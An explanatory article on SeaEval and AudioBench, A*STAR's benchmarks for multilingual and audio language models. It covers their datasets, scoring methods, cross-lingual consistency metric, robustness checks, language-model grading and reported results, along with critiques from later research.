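# SeaEval and AudioBench: A*STAR's benchmarks for multilingual and audio language models

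## Why the benchmarks were built and how SeaEval tests a model

SeaEval and AudioBench are public benchmarks for comparing language models, which researchers in Singapore released in 2023 and 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. SeaEval is for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. In practice, it tests language models that read and write several languages. Its most common score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. AudioBench tests AudioLLMs, which are language models that take sound as well as text as input and answer in text.

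Both benchmarks come from the Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R), a laboratory of the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR), Singapore's lead public research agency. Bin Wang is the first author of both papers, Nancy Chen is the last, and Zhengyuan Liu and Ai Ti Aw worked on both. The SeaEval team posted a first version online in September 2023. *SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the final version, appeared in June 2024 at NAACL, a large conference on language processing. *AudioBench* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to sound.

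Public money paid for both benchmarks. The National Research Foundation, the Singapore government's research funder, supported SeaEval through the national programme AI Singapore. AudioBench was supported under the National Large Language Models Funding Initiative, with AI Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and A\*STAR itself listed as backers. According to A\*STAR's *A sound test for AI listeners* (2026), Chen and Aw also lead work on MERaLiON, A\*STAR's own family of models for the region's languages and speech. They therefore build models that their own benchmarks could be used to test.

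A\*STAR merged I2R with the Institute of High Performance Computing to form the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing, which began operating on 1 July 2026 and took over the projects of both. Chen, Liu and Aw now work there. Wang has left the agency, according to A\*STAR's profile of him.

### What was missing in 2023

Most tests of language models at the time were in English or Chinese, and many drew their questions from school and university examinations. The models were skewed towards English too. It made up close to 90 per cent of the text on which Meta trained LLaMA-2, then a leading open model. A few multilingual tests existed, including M3Exam, which covered nine languages. But a suite assembled from separate national datasets has different questions in each language. It can show that a model scores higher in Chinese than in Indonesian, but not whether users who ask the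 same question in those languages would get the same answer. Wang and Liu thought the answers would often differ. They said in A\*STAR's *Dissolving cross-cultural boundaries* (2025) that multilingual models "often fail to transfer knowledge seamlessly across languages". They also wanted questions about local customs, which no public dataset covered explicitly for the regions they had in mind.

The problem with audio models was more basic, as hardly anyone had tested two of them on the same data. Wang, Zou and colleagues found that the published evaluation of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-Chat used 12 datasets and that of SALMONN, a rival, used 15, but only two datasets appeared in both. Readers therefore could not tell from the two papers which model was better at most tasks. The developers of WavLLM, a later model, compared it with earlier systems, but only on a narrow range of tasks. Scoring was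 also difficult because the older speech metrics were designed for transcripts or labels from a short list, while AudioLLMs answer in free-form sentences.

### What SeaEval contains

Wang, Liu and colleagues took most of SeaEval from existing datasets and wrote the rest themselves. The tasks fall into four groups.

| Group | What the model has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental language tasks | Classify, summarise, translate, answer questions on a text or dialogue | Eight tasks from the English suite GLUE (2,148 samples); OCNLI and C3 in Chinese, DREAM and SAMSum in English (300 each) |
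| Complex reasoning | Answer examination questions across many subjects | MMLU in English; C-Eval and CMMLU in Chinese |
| Cultural understanding | Answer questions on local customs; turn Singlish, Singapore's everyday English, into standard English | SG-Eval, US-Eval, CN-Eval and PH-Eval (over 100 questions each); 546 Singlish sentences |
| Cross-lingual consistency | Answer the same question in seven languages | Cross-MMLU and Cross-LogiQA |

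The total is 13,263 samples. The final paper's table lists 29 datasets, seven of them new, but its opening pages give 28 datasets, six of them new. This is almost certainly because the team added the Philippine dataset late, in November 2023 according to SeaEval's project site, and did not update the opening pages.

Running a large model over every question in every source dataset is expensive, so the team drew random subsets, often of 300 questions. That is enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to reliably rank two models with similar scores. At 50 per cent accuracy, a score from 300 questions has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, so two models four points apart on one such set may be equally good.

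Reusing old datasets has another drawback. BLOOMZ, an open model covering more than 40 languages, had already been trained on material from some of them, including the dialogue sets SAMSum and DREAM. It did very well on SAMSum and the translation set Flores but poorly on many other tasks, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating those two scores as a fair comparison. On the rest of the ordinary tasks, the models mostly ranked as one would expect in 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 ahead of ChatGPT (the older GPT-3.5). Surprisingly, Baichuan-2, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters, beat the LLaMA-2 model of the same size in English as well as in Chinese. The team attributed this to the quality and diversity of the training data.

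### From a free-text reply to a score

A benchmark has to turn a model's sentences into a score. For summaries and translations, Wang and colleagues used the standard measures, ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and phrases that a model's output shares with a human reference. They converted nearly all the other tasks to multiple choice, including some, such as emotion classification, that were not originally in that format.

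That still leaves the job of finding the chosen option in the reply. A model may write "(C)", or "Blue", or a paragraph of explanation with the answer somewhere inside. SeaEval's program works through the reply as follows:

1. It splits the reply into sentences.
2. In each sentence it looks for an option letter, such as "(C)".
3. If a sentence has no letter, it looks for the wording of an option, such as "Blue", and counts the sentence as a vote for that option. A sentence with neither counts as "N.A."
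4. It takes the majority vote over all the sentences as the model's answer.

One question in the suite is which light a prism bends more than green, with red, yellow, blue and "none of these" as the options. Suppose a model replies in three sentences that red bends less than green, that blue has a shorter wavelength, and that the answer is (C). The program counts the first sentence as a vote for red and the other two as votes for blue, so it correctly records C. But if the model spends two sentences explaining why red is wrong and one choosing (C), red wins the vote and the model loses a mark for a right answer. Wang and colleagues say they compared a few variants and found this one robust across models and languages, but they give no error rate. This kind of error would be more likely with models that reason at length before answering, as many now do, than with the terse models of 2023.

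The team mostly tested models "zero-shot", with an instruction and a question but no worked examples. This is closer to real use, since ordinary users do not supply examples. The choice of examples can also change the score, because a model may lean towards the answer that appears most often or last among them. Without examples, however, a model that has not been trained to follow instructions may fail to answer in a usable form even when it has the knowledge. SeaEval's later code therefore gives five examples to such base models and none to the chat versions.

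### Five wordings of the same instruction

Instruction sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when someone rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. To measure it, Wang and colleagues worked with language-processing experts to write five paraphrases of the instruction for each dataset. For example, one tells the model to "select the most appropriate answer" and another asks it to kindly choose the correct one. They test every model with all five and report the median score.

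On MMLU, scores varied most with the wording for the LLaMA-2 models and less for the ChatGPT models. A single wording can favour one model, probably because developers teach models to follow instructions with large sets of templates, and a phrase that resembles one model's templates may be new to another. Suppose model X scores 40, 48, 50, 51 and 62 under the five wordings, and model Y scores 54, 55, 55, 56 and 56. A benchmark that used only the last wording would put X six points ahead, but Y's median score is five points higher.

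Some of this movement may come from the marking rather than the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates, and scored most of the answers both by conventional automatic rules and with a language model as judge. On a set of school science questions, the score of Google's Gemma-2 under the rules ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template. With the judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became far more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

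This is a real objection to the 2023 finding, but it applies only in part. The rule that failed so badly there compared the probabilities a model assigned to each option, whereas SeaEval scores what the model wrote. The conventional rules did about as well as the judge on mathematics problems, where they included careful parsing of the answer. SeaEval's sentence vote is probably more reliable than comparing probabilities but less reliable than careful parsing. The human graders whom Hua and colleagues recruited also found that the wording changed whether a model's answer was correct on 27 per cent of the sampled questions. On the other 73 per cent, the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

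Later work also suggests that scores depend on how the prompt is worded. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements, including a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompt for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, which SeaEval also covered. It also cites a study of 20 models in which paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Newer models still have this problem. In *Brittlebench* (2026), the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell about as much as that of open models when the testers altered individual words or added context, though padding around the prompt affected it fairly little.

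Using five wordings was therefore a sound precaution, and taking the median keeps one unlucky phrase from ruining a model's score. But the median hides how much scores vary between wordings, which matters to a user who types a single instruction. The paper shows this variation as error bars for six representative models. The true range is probably wider, because five paraphrases from one team are a small sample of how people write.

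### Shuffled options

The other robustness check tests whether the order of the answer options affects a model's score. Wang and colleagues rearranged the options in two datasets and compared the scores of LLaMA-2 and Baichuan-2 models. Scores changed with the order, especially for the smaller models, which were partly choosing answers by position.

If the correct answers are unevenly spread across the option letters, a model that picks the same letter whenever it is unsure can gain an unearned advantage. A model that knows half the answers and picks (A) for the rest scores 62.5 per cent if (A) is correct for a quarter of the questions, but 70 per cent if (A) is correct for 40 per cent of them. A model that habitually picks (D) would lose marks in the second case. SeaEval shuffles the options wherever it can, leaving in place those that depend on position, such as "all of the above".

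A model that copes well with rewording can still be sensitive to the order of the options. ChatGPT was among the steadier models in the paraphrase test, but *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that it changed its answer on more than 85 per cent of the items in three relation-extraction datasets when the researchers shuffled the list of labels. It did so on 36 per cent of a set of banking queries. Those tasks offer long lists of labels, so they are a harder test than a question with four options.

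Shuffling the options removes the systematic advantage, but a model can still guess by position, so its score after one shuffle depends partly on luck. It is more thorough to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and take the majority answer. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found that audio models' scores and rankings changed considerably with the order, and reports that this method reduces the bias. The effect of shuffling varies by model. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a test of models that take in video and sound, shuffling changed the scores of five of eight open models by two points or less on questions with misleading cues. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni fell by 11.2 points and another model gained 5.4, and their scores under a fixed order gave no sign of these changes.

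### What SeaEval leaves out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that seven languages and four countries are few for a multilingual suite, since Southeast Asia alone has many more. Adding more is slow and expensive because it requires native speakers and people who know the local customs. The researchers hope that automated data collection will help.

SeaEval also has no open-ended, chatbot-style questions, which may have several good answers and lead to further conversation. The team left them out because it had no scoring method it trusted. The usual method was to have a strong model grade the answers, but its grades may differ from those of human readers. AudioBench, a year later, used this method anyway. SeaEval does not score speed or running cost either. It also has no safety tests, so a model could top every SeaEval table and still give harmful or biased answers in any of the seven languages.

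## How SeaEval measures consistency across languages and cultural knowledge

SeaEval's main addition to earlier multilingual tests is a score for cross-lingual consistency, which measures how often a model picks the same option for the same question in different languages, whether or not that option is right. Wang and colleagues expect a good model to answer a factual question the same way in any language. They do not expect this for questions about local customs, which they test separately with question sets on four countries.

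### The parallel questions

The team built two datasets to measure consistency. Cross-MMLU takes its questions from MMLU, and Cross-LogiQA takes its questions from LogiQA 2.0, a collection of logic puzzles. One puzzle describes a gathering where all the bankers are athletes and none of the lawyers are bankers. It follows that some of the athletes, the bankers, are not lawyers. The team chose questions about science, common sense and logic because the answers should not depend on where someone asks.

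Each question appears in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Spanish, Vietnamese, Malay and Filipino. If a question did not already exist in a language, the team translated it with Google Translate and asked native speakers to correct the result.

The SeaEval paper lists 900 samples for Cross-MMLU and 1,056 for Cross-LogiQA. Both numbers divide evenly by six but not by seven, which gives 150 and 176 distinct questions in six languages. The counts probably date from before November 2023, when the datasets reached seven languages, according to SeaEval's project site. Filipino was probably added last, since the paper's charts of stricter scoring leave it out.

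### From answers to a score

To score consistency, one first decides how many languages, s, must agree. For each question, one then takes every possible set of s languages and checks whether the model chose the same option in all of them. The score is the share of sets that agree, averaged over all N questions:

> Consistency(s) = agreeing sets, added up over all questions ÷ (N × number of possible sets)

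Seven languages make 21 pairs or 35 triples. Wang and colleagues use triples by default, partly so that models that lack some of the languages can take part, and partly because they thought it too strict to demand agreement across all of them. They then combine consistency with accuracy in a score called AC3, the harmonic mean of the two:

> AC3 = 2 × accuracy × consistency ÷ (accuracy + consistency)

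A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers than an ordinary average is, so a model needs both numbers to be high to score well.

The question about which light a prism bends more than green shows how this works. ChatGPT answered it as follows:

| ChatGPT's choice | Languages |
|---|---|
| (A) Red, wrong | Chinese, Spanish, Malay, Filipino |
| (C) Blue, right | English, Vietnamese |
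| (D) None of these, wrong | Indonesian |

The four languages with (A) make six agreeing pairs and the two with (C) make one, so 7 of the 21 pairs agree, or 33 per cent. Only the group of four is large enough to contain agreeing triples. It contains four of the 35 possible triples, all on the wrong answer, so consistency at the default setting is 11 per cent. Accuracy is two in seven, or 29 per cent. If ChatGPT had answered a whole dataset like this, its AC3 would be 16 per cent.

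The team also tried the question in nine more languages. ChatGPT answered correctly in 8 of the 16 languages, including Turkish, Arabic and Romanian but not German or Spanish. On this question at least, it did not simply do better in the languages with the most text online.

### The 2023 results

GPT-4 was the most consistent model on Cross-MMLU, with a score of 75 per cent. BLOOMZ scored 54 per cent and ChatGPT 47 per cent, although BLOOMZ had the lowest accuracy of the six models compared. The team suggests that BLOOMZ was consistent because its developers trained it on a more even mix of languages and then tuned it on instructions in many of them. With only 150 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of up to eight points either way, so BLOOMZ's lead over ChatGPT could be luck, though BLOOMZ also led ChatGPT on Cross-LogiQA, which makes that less likely.

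Scores fell when answers had to match across more languages. With six languages, leaving out Filipino, GPT-4's consistency on Cross-MMLU dropped to 64 per cent. ChatGPT's dropped to about 26 per cent on both datasets, so it gave the same answer in all six languages to about one question in four.

Models were usually most accurate in English, and did better in Chinese and Spanish than in Indonesian, Vietnamese or Malay. A\*STAR reports that GPT-4's accuracy dropped by over 10 per cent from English to languages such as Vietnamese. Smaller models still had large gaps between languages a year or so later. In *MERaLiON* (2025), a paper on one of A\*STAR's own models, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 82 per cent on Cross-MMLU in English, 66 per cent in Indonesian and 63 per cent in Chinese.

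### Where the problem stands now

The best models are now almost as accurate in other major languages as in English. Anthropic reports that on a translated version of MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, achieved 98.2 per cent of its English score in Spanish, 97.3 per cent in Indonesian and 96.9 per cent in Chinese, though only 79.7 per cent in Yoruba.

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still give different answers in them. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in the original Persian and in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy differed by only 0.2 points between the two languages, because it got about as many questions right only in English as only in Persian. But it chose the same option in both languages for just 74.8 per cent of the questions. The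 figure was also 74.8 per cent for Grok 4, 82.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.4 per cent for GPT-5.

Language probably doesn't explain all of these changes. The researchers ran each question only once per language, and a model may also change its answer when asked the same question twice in English. They also left the interface's web search on, so the models may have found different pages in each language. The figures aren't directly comparable with SeaEval's, because they cover pairs of languages rather than triples and come from harder questions.

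Consistency varies a lot between models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes and Claude on 93.8 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for a Llama model and 50 per cent for a Mistral model. These are questions of opinion, so the results do not show whether a model's factual knowledge is consistent. On factual questions, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that larger models were more accurate across six languages, but several with over 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages.

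The best models now answer more consistently across languages, but on hard questions the leading models of late 2025 still changed their answer between two languages about one time in five. Later models may well do better.

One cause seems to be that a model can have learned a fact but fail to recall it in some languages. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested a model on general facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages they tested. When asked directly, the model answered 66.5 per cent of questions correctly in English but only 37.3 per cent in Chinese. The researchers then told it to work out where a fact came from, choose a language to reason in and translate the answer back. A majority vote over 13 such attempts raised accuracy in Chinese to 66.6 per cent without new training or outside information, so much of the missing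 knowledge was already in the model.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

SeaEval's consistency score gives a model as much credit for repeating a mistake across languages as for repeating a right answer. This matters because models often repeat their mistakes. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad's counts imply that GPT-5 was wrong in both languages on 56 questions and chose the same wrong option on 46 of them. If it had picked among the three wrong options at random, it would have matched on about 19.

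In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found something similar on finance questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, including translation into Spanish, French and German, and tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The odds of an error were about eight times higher when the answers varied, but the models still gave 60 per cent of their wrong answers with high consistency.

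AC3 only partly corrects for this. Suppose model X has 40 per cent accuracy and 80 per cent consistency, while model Y has 55 per cent accuracy and 50 per cent consistency. X gets an AC3 of 53 per cent and Y gets 52, so X scores higher despite being right much less often. An extreme case would be a model that always picks (A). SeaEval's published examples keep the options in the same order in every language, so this model would be perfectly consistent. If (A) were right a quarter of the time, the model's AC3 would be 40 per cent, the same as that of a model with 40 per cent accuracy and 40 per cent consistency.

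Developers can also raise consistency without adding much knowledge. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to rank answer options the same way in every language. On translated MMLU questions, this raised a consistency score based on those rankings by 9 to 12 points, but accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 points. The same training would probably raise a model's AC3 by more than its gain in accuracy justifies.

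Counting shared errors can help a developer diagnose a model. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, treats them as a sign that a model handles different languages through the same internal representations. If so, correcting a fact in one language might correct it in the others. But a user who wants a right answer doesn't benefit when a model gives the same wrong one in seven languages.

Three later papers offer alternatives:

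- *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, takes the questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of two languages and reports how many it answers correctly in both. In the prism example, 11 of the 21 pairs include a right answer and only one has two, so the score would be 9 per cent instead of 33.
- Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, subtract the agreement that one would expect by chance, given how often the model uses each option. A model that always picks (A) then scores zero.
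- Diskind and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy. They sort pairs of answers into both right, one right and both wrong, and compare how often two methods agree within each group. By this test, asking through several languages and combining the answers raised consistency by six points more than the gain in accuracy could explain.

The *MultiLoKo* measure is probably the best replacement for most readers because it is simple and does not count shared errors. SeaEval could calculate it from the answers it already collects.

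### When the translation changes the question

Some inconsistency may come from the test itself. The Vietnamese version of the prism question translates "green" as "xanh", which can mean green or blue. The option for blue is "xanh da trời" (sky blue), which suggests that "xanh" alone means green. But a reader could also take the question to ask which light bends more than blue. None of the listed colours does, so the answer would be (D). ChatGPT chose (C) and was marked correct. A model that read "xanh" as blue would have lost marks for both accuracy and consistency.

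Native speakers checked the translations fairly quickly. Wang and colleagues say that one round of corrections took about three to five hours per language and dataset, which works out to one to two minutes per question.

Even a few such flaws would matter, because one bad translation can make a model look inconsistent in every set of languages that includes it. Suppose each of the six translations has an error that changes the answer in 5 per cent of the questions, and the errors all fall on different questions. A model that answered every question correctly as written would then score 87 per cent for consistency over triples, and 70 per cent if all seven languages had to agree. Nobody has published the true error rate, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's shortfall from 100 per cent was due to the model rather than the translations.

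Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad used a simple check for flawed translations that would help here. They looked for questions on which at least three of their four models did better in the same language, since a flawed translation should affect several models at once. They found five such questions out of 433.

### Questions about local customs

A model can be right to answer the same question differently in different languages. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip at a restaurant, where the usual answer would be yes in English and no in Japanese. Other cases are less clear. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes one group of researchers who treat the right medical answer as the same in every language, and another who think it should fit the patient's linguistic and cultural context.

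SeaEval avoids most of this difficulty by putting cultural questions in separate sets, each in one language. SG-Eval has 102 questions on Singapore, US-Eval 102 on the United States, CN-Eval 105 on China and PH-Eval 100 on the Philippines. The team hired linguistic experts to compile the questions from residents' suggestions, government websites, history textbooks and exams, heritage materials and earlier academic datasets. The Chinese and American sets also include questions from MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU, which were already public, so some models may have seen those questions in training.

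The team's main example asks which of four Singaporean drinks has the most calories: Teh O, Teh Siew Dai, Kopi or Kopi C. A model has to work through several steps:

1. Understand the words. "Teh" is Hokkien for tea, "siew dai" is Cantonese for less sweet and "kopi" is Malay for coffee.
2. Know the recipes. Teh O is tea with sugar and no milk. Plain teh has condensed milk and sugar, so Teh Siew Dai is a less sweet version of that. Kopi is coffee with condensed milk, and Kopi C is coffee with evaporated milk and sugar.
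3. Compare the calories. Tea and coffee have almost none, so the milk and sugar decide it. Condensed milk already contains a lot of sugar, and the answer is Kopi.

The last step, that Kopi C has fewer calories than Kopi, does not follow from the ingredients alone. Kopi C contains both milk and sugar, so one also has to know roughly how much of each goes into the cup.

Baichuan-2 beat even GPT-4 on CN-Eval. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's knowledge of a culture depends on a large and varied body of text from that culture. That is plausible, since Baichuan-2's developers concentrated on Chinese and English.

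Each set has only about 100 questions, so a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but not enough to separate models with close scores. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 20 of the 100 questions. If one model gets 15 of those and the other gets 5, the ten-point lead just passes the usual test of statistical significance, but an eight-point lead, from a split of 14 to 6, does not. The paper's error bars do not include this uncertainty because they cover only differences in the wording of the instruction. A margin of three points would have required about 900 questions per country.

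### Reasoning or recall

Wang and colleagues describe these sets as tests of cultural reasoning, but many of the questions seem to test recall. One from US-Eval asks which way most Americans turn their clocks in spring. Another, from CN-Eval, asks what a Qing dynasty official meant by inviting a guest to drink tea. He meant that the meeting was over, which a model could hardly work out without having read it. The drinks question does require reasoning, unless the model has read a calorie ranking of Singaporean drinks. The team could have separated recall from reasoning by also asking what each drink contains. A model that knew the recipes but chose the wrong drink would have failed at reasoning.

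The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier, because the right answer is among the options. Qi and colleagues used both multiple-choice and open-ended questions to check whether their consistency training had damaged cultural knowledge. They found no systematic harm on the multiple-choice questions, but when the model had to write its own answer, accuracy sometimes fell, especially in languages other than English. A benchmark with only multiple-choice questions could miss such damage.

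Three of the four sets are in English. This is reasonable for the United States and for Singapore, where English is the main working language, but less suitable for the Philippines, where many people would ask about local customs in Filipino. Wang and colleagues say that some cultural expressions are hard to convey in another language and are best kept in the original.

The published examples also tend to make the culture obvious, with phrases such as "in Singapore" or "most Americans". In ordinary use, a model often has to infer which culture a question is about, and it may do so from the language alone. Resck and colleagues give the example of a model that has been told its user is British. When the user asks an open question about literature, the model answers Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. SeaEval cannot detect this mistake because each of its cultural questions appears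 in only one language.

The fifth cultural dataset is the Singlish translation task. One of its sentences praises a dish of fried noodles as "damn sedap", using the Malay word for delicious. Translation tests understanding more directly than a multiple-choice question, but BLEU measures only how closely the wording matches one human translation. The human translator rendered "shiok", a Singlish word of approval, as "super enjoyable", so a model that wrote "really great" would score lower despite translating it well. A model that copied the sentence unchanged would still score some points because Singlish and standard English share so many words.

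## How AudioBench tests models that listen

Marking free text is a side issue in SeaEval but central to AudioBench, where most questions ask for an answer in the model's own words. The test program gives an AudioLLM a sound clip and a request, then compares the reply with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues wanted the test to resemble the way people would use such models. The clips are all in English and cover three areas:

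- Speech, where the words matter. In one clip a woman asks a man how to find an address, and he offers her a street map. The question is what she wants to do, and the answer is to find a place.
- Background sounds. One clip is of waves, and the question is "Are there waves?"
- Voice, or what researchers call paralinguistic information, which is carried by the voice and not by the words. In one clip someone says "Thank you", and the model has to choose among seven emotions. The reference answer is sad, which nobody could tell from the words.

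These areas divide into eight tasks and 26 datasets.

| Area | Task | Datasets | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Transcribe a recording | LibriSpeech (clean and other), CommonVoice, People's Speech, GigaSpeech, TED-LIUM 3 (short clips and whole talks), Earnings-21, Earnings-22 | Word error rate |
| Speech | Answer questions about what someone said | SLUE-P2-SQA5; new: CN-College-Listen, DREAM-TTS, Public-SG-SpeechQA | Judge |
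| Speech | Follow a spoken instruction | New: ALPACA-Audio, OpenHermes-Audio | Judge |
| Background sounds | Answer questions about sounds | Clotho-AQA; new: WavCaps-QA, AudioCaps-QA | Judge |
| Background sounds | Describe a clip | WavCaps, AudioCaps | Judge and METEOR |
| Voice | Recognise emotion | IEMOCAP-Emotion, MELD-Emotion, MELD-Sentiment | Judge |
| Voice | Recognise accent | VoxCeleb1-Accent | Judge |
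| Voice | Recognise gender | VoxCeleb1-Gender, IEMOCAP-Gender | Judge |

The suite has over 100,000 samples and 400 hours of sound, spread very unevenly across its datasets. By Wang and colleagues' counts, transcription takes up nearly three quarters of the hours, mainly because the two Earnings sets consist of company conference calls that last almost an hour on average. The two spoken-instruction sets have only 100 samples each. Some datasets also share recordings. For example, the accent and gender questions on VoxCeleb1 use the same 4,874 clips.

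### How the team made the new datasets

Seven of the datasets are new, although A\*STAR counts six. Three of them use synthesized speech. For DREAM-TTS, the team had a text-to-speech program read aloud the written dialogues of DREAM, which SeaEval uses as a reading test. The program used 60 voices, each matched to the character's gender. For ALPACA-Audio and OpenHermes-Audio, the team synthesized speech from instructions that other researchers had written for text models. One instruction is to identify the type of the sentence "she can play guitar". Reviewers kept about a tenth of the spoken instructions, choosing those that sounded right and made sense as things a person might say aloud.

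CN-College-Listen comes from the English listening section of China's college entrance examinations. The team collected 271 questions itself and took another 2,000 from the developers of WavLLM, one of the models it tested. The exams are multiple choice. The paper says the team removed the options to make the questions open-ended, but the example it prints still includes them. This affects how to interpret the scores, because a model given three options would get a third of the questions right by guessing.

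Public-SG-SpeechQA uses four speeches by Singaporean politicians, each between 20 minutes and an hour long. The team split the transcripts by topic and had a small language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, write five questions and answers for each segment. Human reviewers threw out about 30 per cent, leaving 688 question-answer pairs. That implies about 200 segments, so most segments appear several times with different questions. With only four speeches, the set is weak evidence of how well a model would handle Singaporean speakers in general.

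The team made WavCaps-QA and AudioCaps-QA in a similar way. They used a small Llama 3 model to generate questions from the written captions of sound clips, and people then corrected them. Each set has just over 300 questions. Some reveal too much. A model could answer one from AudioCaps-QA without hearing the clip, because it asks what kind of object is likely to produce "a constant rattling noise and sharp vibrations". The reference answer, a loose or worn-out bolt, is only a guess from the caption, so a model that correctly recognised some other rattling machine could lose marks.

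### Word error rate

For transcription, the suite uses word error rate (WER), the standard measure in speech recognition:

> WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

In one LibriSpeech clip, the speaker says "The history of the house is plain now". If a model transcribes this as "The history of the old house is plane", it has added "old", replaced "plain" with "plane" and left out "now". Three errors in eight words give a word error rate (WER) of 37.5 per cent.

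A lower WER is better, and it can exceed 100 per cent because added words count as errors. If a model put "Here is the transcription" before a perfect transcript of this clip, the four extra words would give it a WER of 50 per cent unless the program removed them first. WER also counts all errors equally, so writing "plane" for "plain" raises the score as much as leaving out a "not".

### Grading by another model

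For everything except transcription, AudioBench uses a language model as judge. The grading works as follows:

1. The AudioLLM hears the clip and writes its answer.
2. The program puts the question, the reference answer and the model's answer into a written prompt. The judge does not hear the clip.
3. The prompt asks for a grade from 0 to 5. An answer with wrong or irrelevant information gets 0, one that is broadly right but lacks detail or precision gets 3, and one that fully matches the reference gets 5. For some tasks the judge only marks the answer right or wrong.
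4. The judge writes a short explanation and then the grade.
5. The program rescales the grades to 100 points.

A model can score 60 on the five-point scale by giving a vague answer worth 3 every time, or by giving perfect answers to three questions in five and useless ones to the rest. A score of 60 therefore does not mean that 60 per cent of the answers were right.

The usual judge at the time was GPT-4, but it cost money and OpenAI kept updating it, which could change the scores. Wang and colleagues looked for a free replacement among three open models. They took SALMONN's answers on three datasets, one from each area, and had GPT-4 and the three candidates grade them. They calculated the rank correlation between each candidate's grades and GPT-4's, which is 1 if two judges put the answers in the same order. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct agreed most closely with GPT-4, with correlations above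 0.85 on all three datasets. It beat Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically for grading.

This is good evidence that Llama 3 could replace GPT-4 as the judge, but not that either grades well. The team didn't compare the grades with those of human listeners. It also used answers from only one model, so the check doesn't test whether the judge is fair to models with different styles. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether one judge gives higher grades than the other. If Llama 3 gave every answer one point more than GPT-4, the correlation would be 1 and every score would be 20 points higher.

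### The original results

The paper's results are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The team tested four "end-to-end" AudioLLMs, which process sound directly: SALMONN, WavLLM, and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct. They compared these with a cascade, in which OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the speech and a text-only model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, answered from the transcript.

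| Dataset | SALMONN | Qwen-Audio-Chat | WavLLM | Qwen2-Audio | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED-LIUM 3, short clips (WER) | 8.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| TED-LIUM 3, whole talks (WER) | 18.4 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 95.4 | 4.8 |
| Earnings-21 (WER) | 26.9 | 38.5 | 64.5 | 98.7 | 11.8 |
| DREAM-TTS | 55.9 | 57.8 | 64.6 | 66.7 | 86.1 |
| ALPACA-Audio | 12.4 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 52.6 | 70.8 |
| AudioCaps-QA | 47.0 | 48.0 | 29.8 | 45.8 | 16.7 |
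| VoxCeleb1-Accent | 28.1 | 45.7 | 37.7 | 29.2 | 39.3 |
| VoxCeleb1-Gender | 88.9 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 99.1 | 53.4 |

The cascade usually did best when the answer depended on the words spoken. It had the lowest word error rate on all nine transcription sets and the highest score on five of the six other speech sets. On the sixth, SLUE-P2-SQA5, WavLLM beat it by less than a point. Wang and colleagues credit Whisper's accurate transcripts and Llama 3's reasoning, and suggest that AudioLLMs may distort the speech when they combine it with text.

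Part of the cascade's lead may come from how the team built the tests. On the three sets with synthesized speech, it beat the best AudioLLM by 18 to 19 points. On the other three, it ranged from 11 points ahead to one point behind. Synthesized speech is clean and easy to transcribe, and it carries little emotion or emphasis for a transcript to lose. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the cascade's answering model and may have scored its style more highly, but this can't be the main reason for the lead, because the cascade also won on transcription, which was scored without a judge.

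On background sounds, the cascade came last on all three question sets because it works from a transcript, which leaves those sounds out. WavLLM also did badly, probably because its developers had concentrated on speech. The results for describing sound clips show why the team wanted a judge as well as METEOR, an older score that compares a caption's wording with a human one. On WavCaps, the cascade scored 13.9 on METEOR and SALMONN scored 17.7, although the cascade had no access to the sounds. Their scores from the judge were 3.5 and 21.2.

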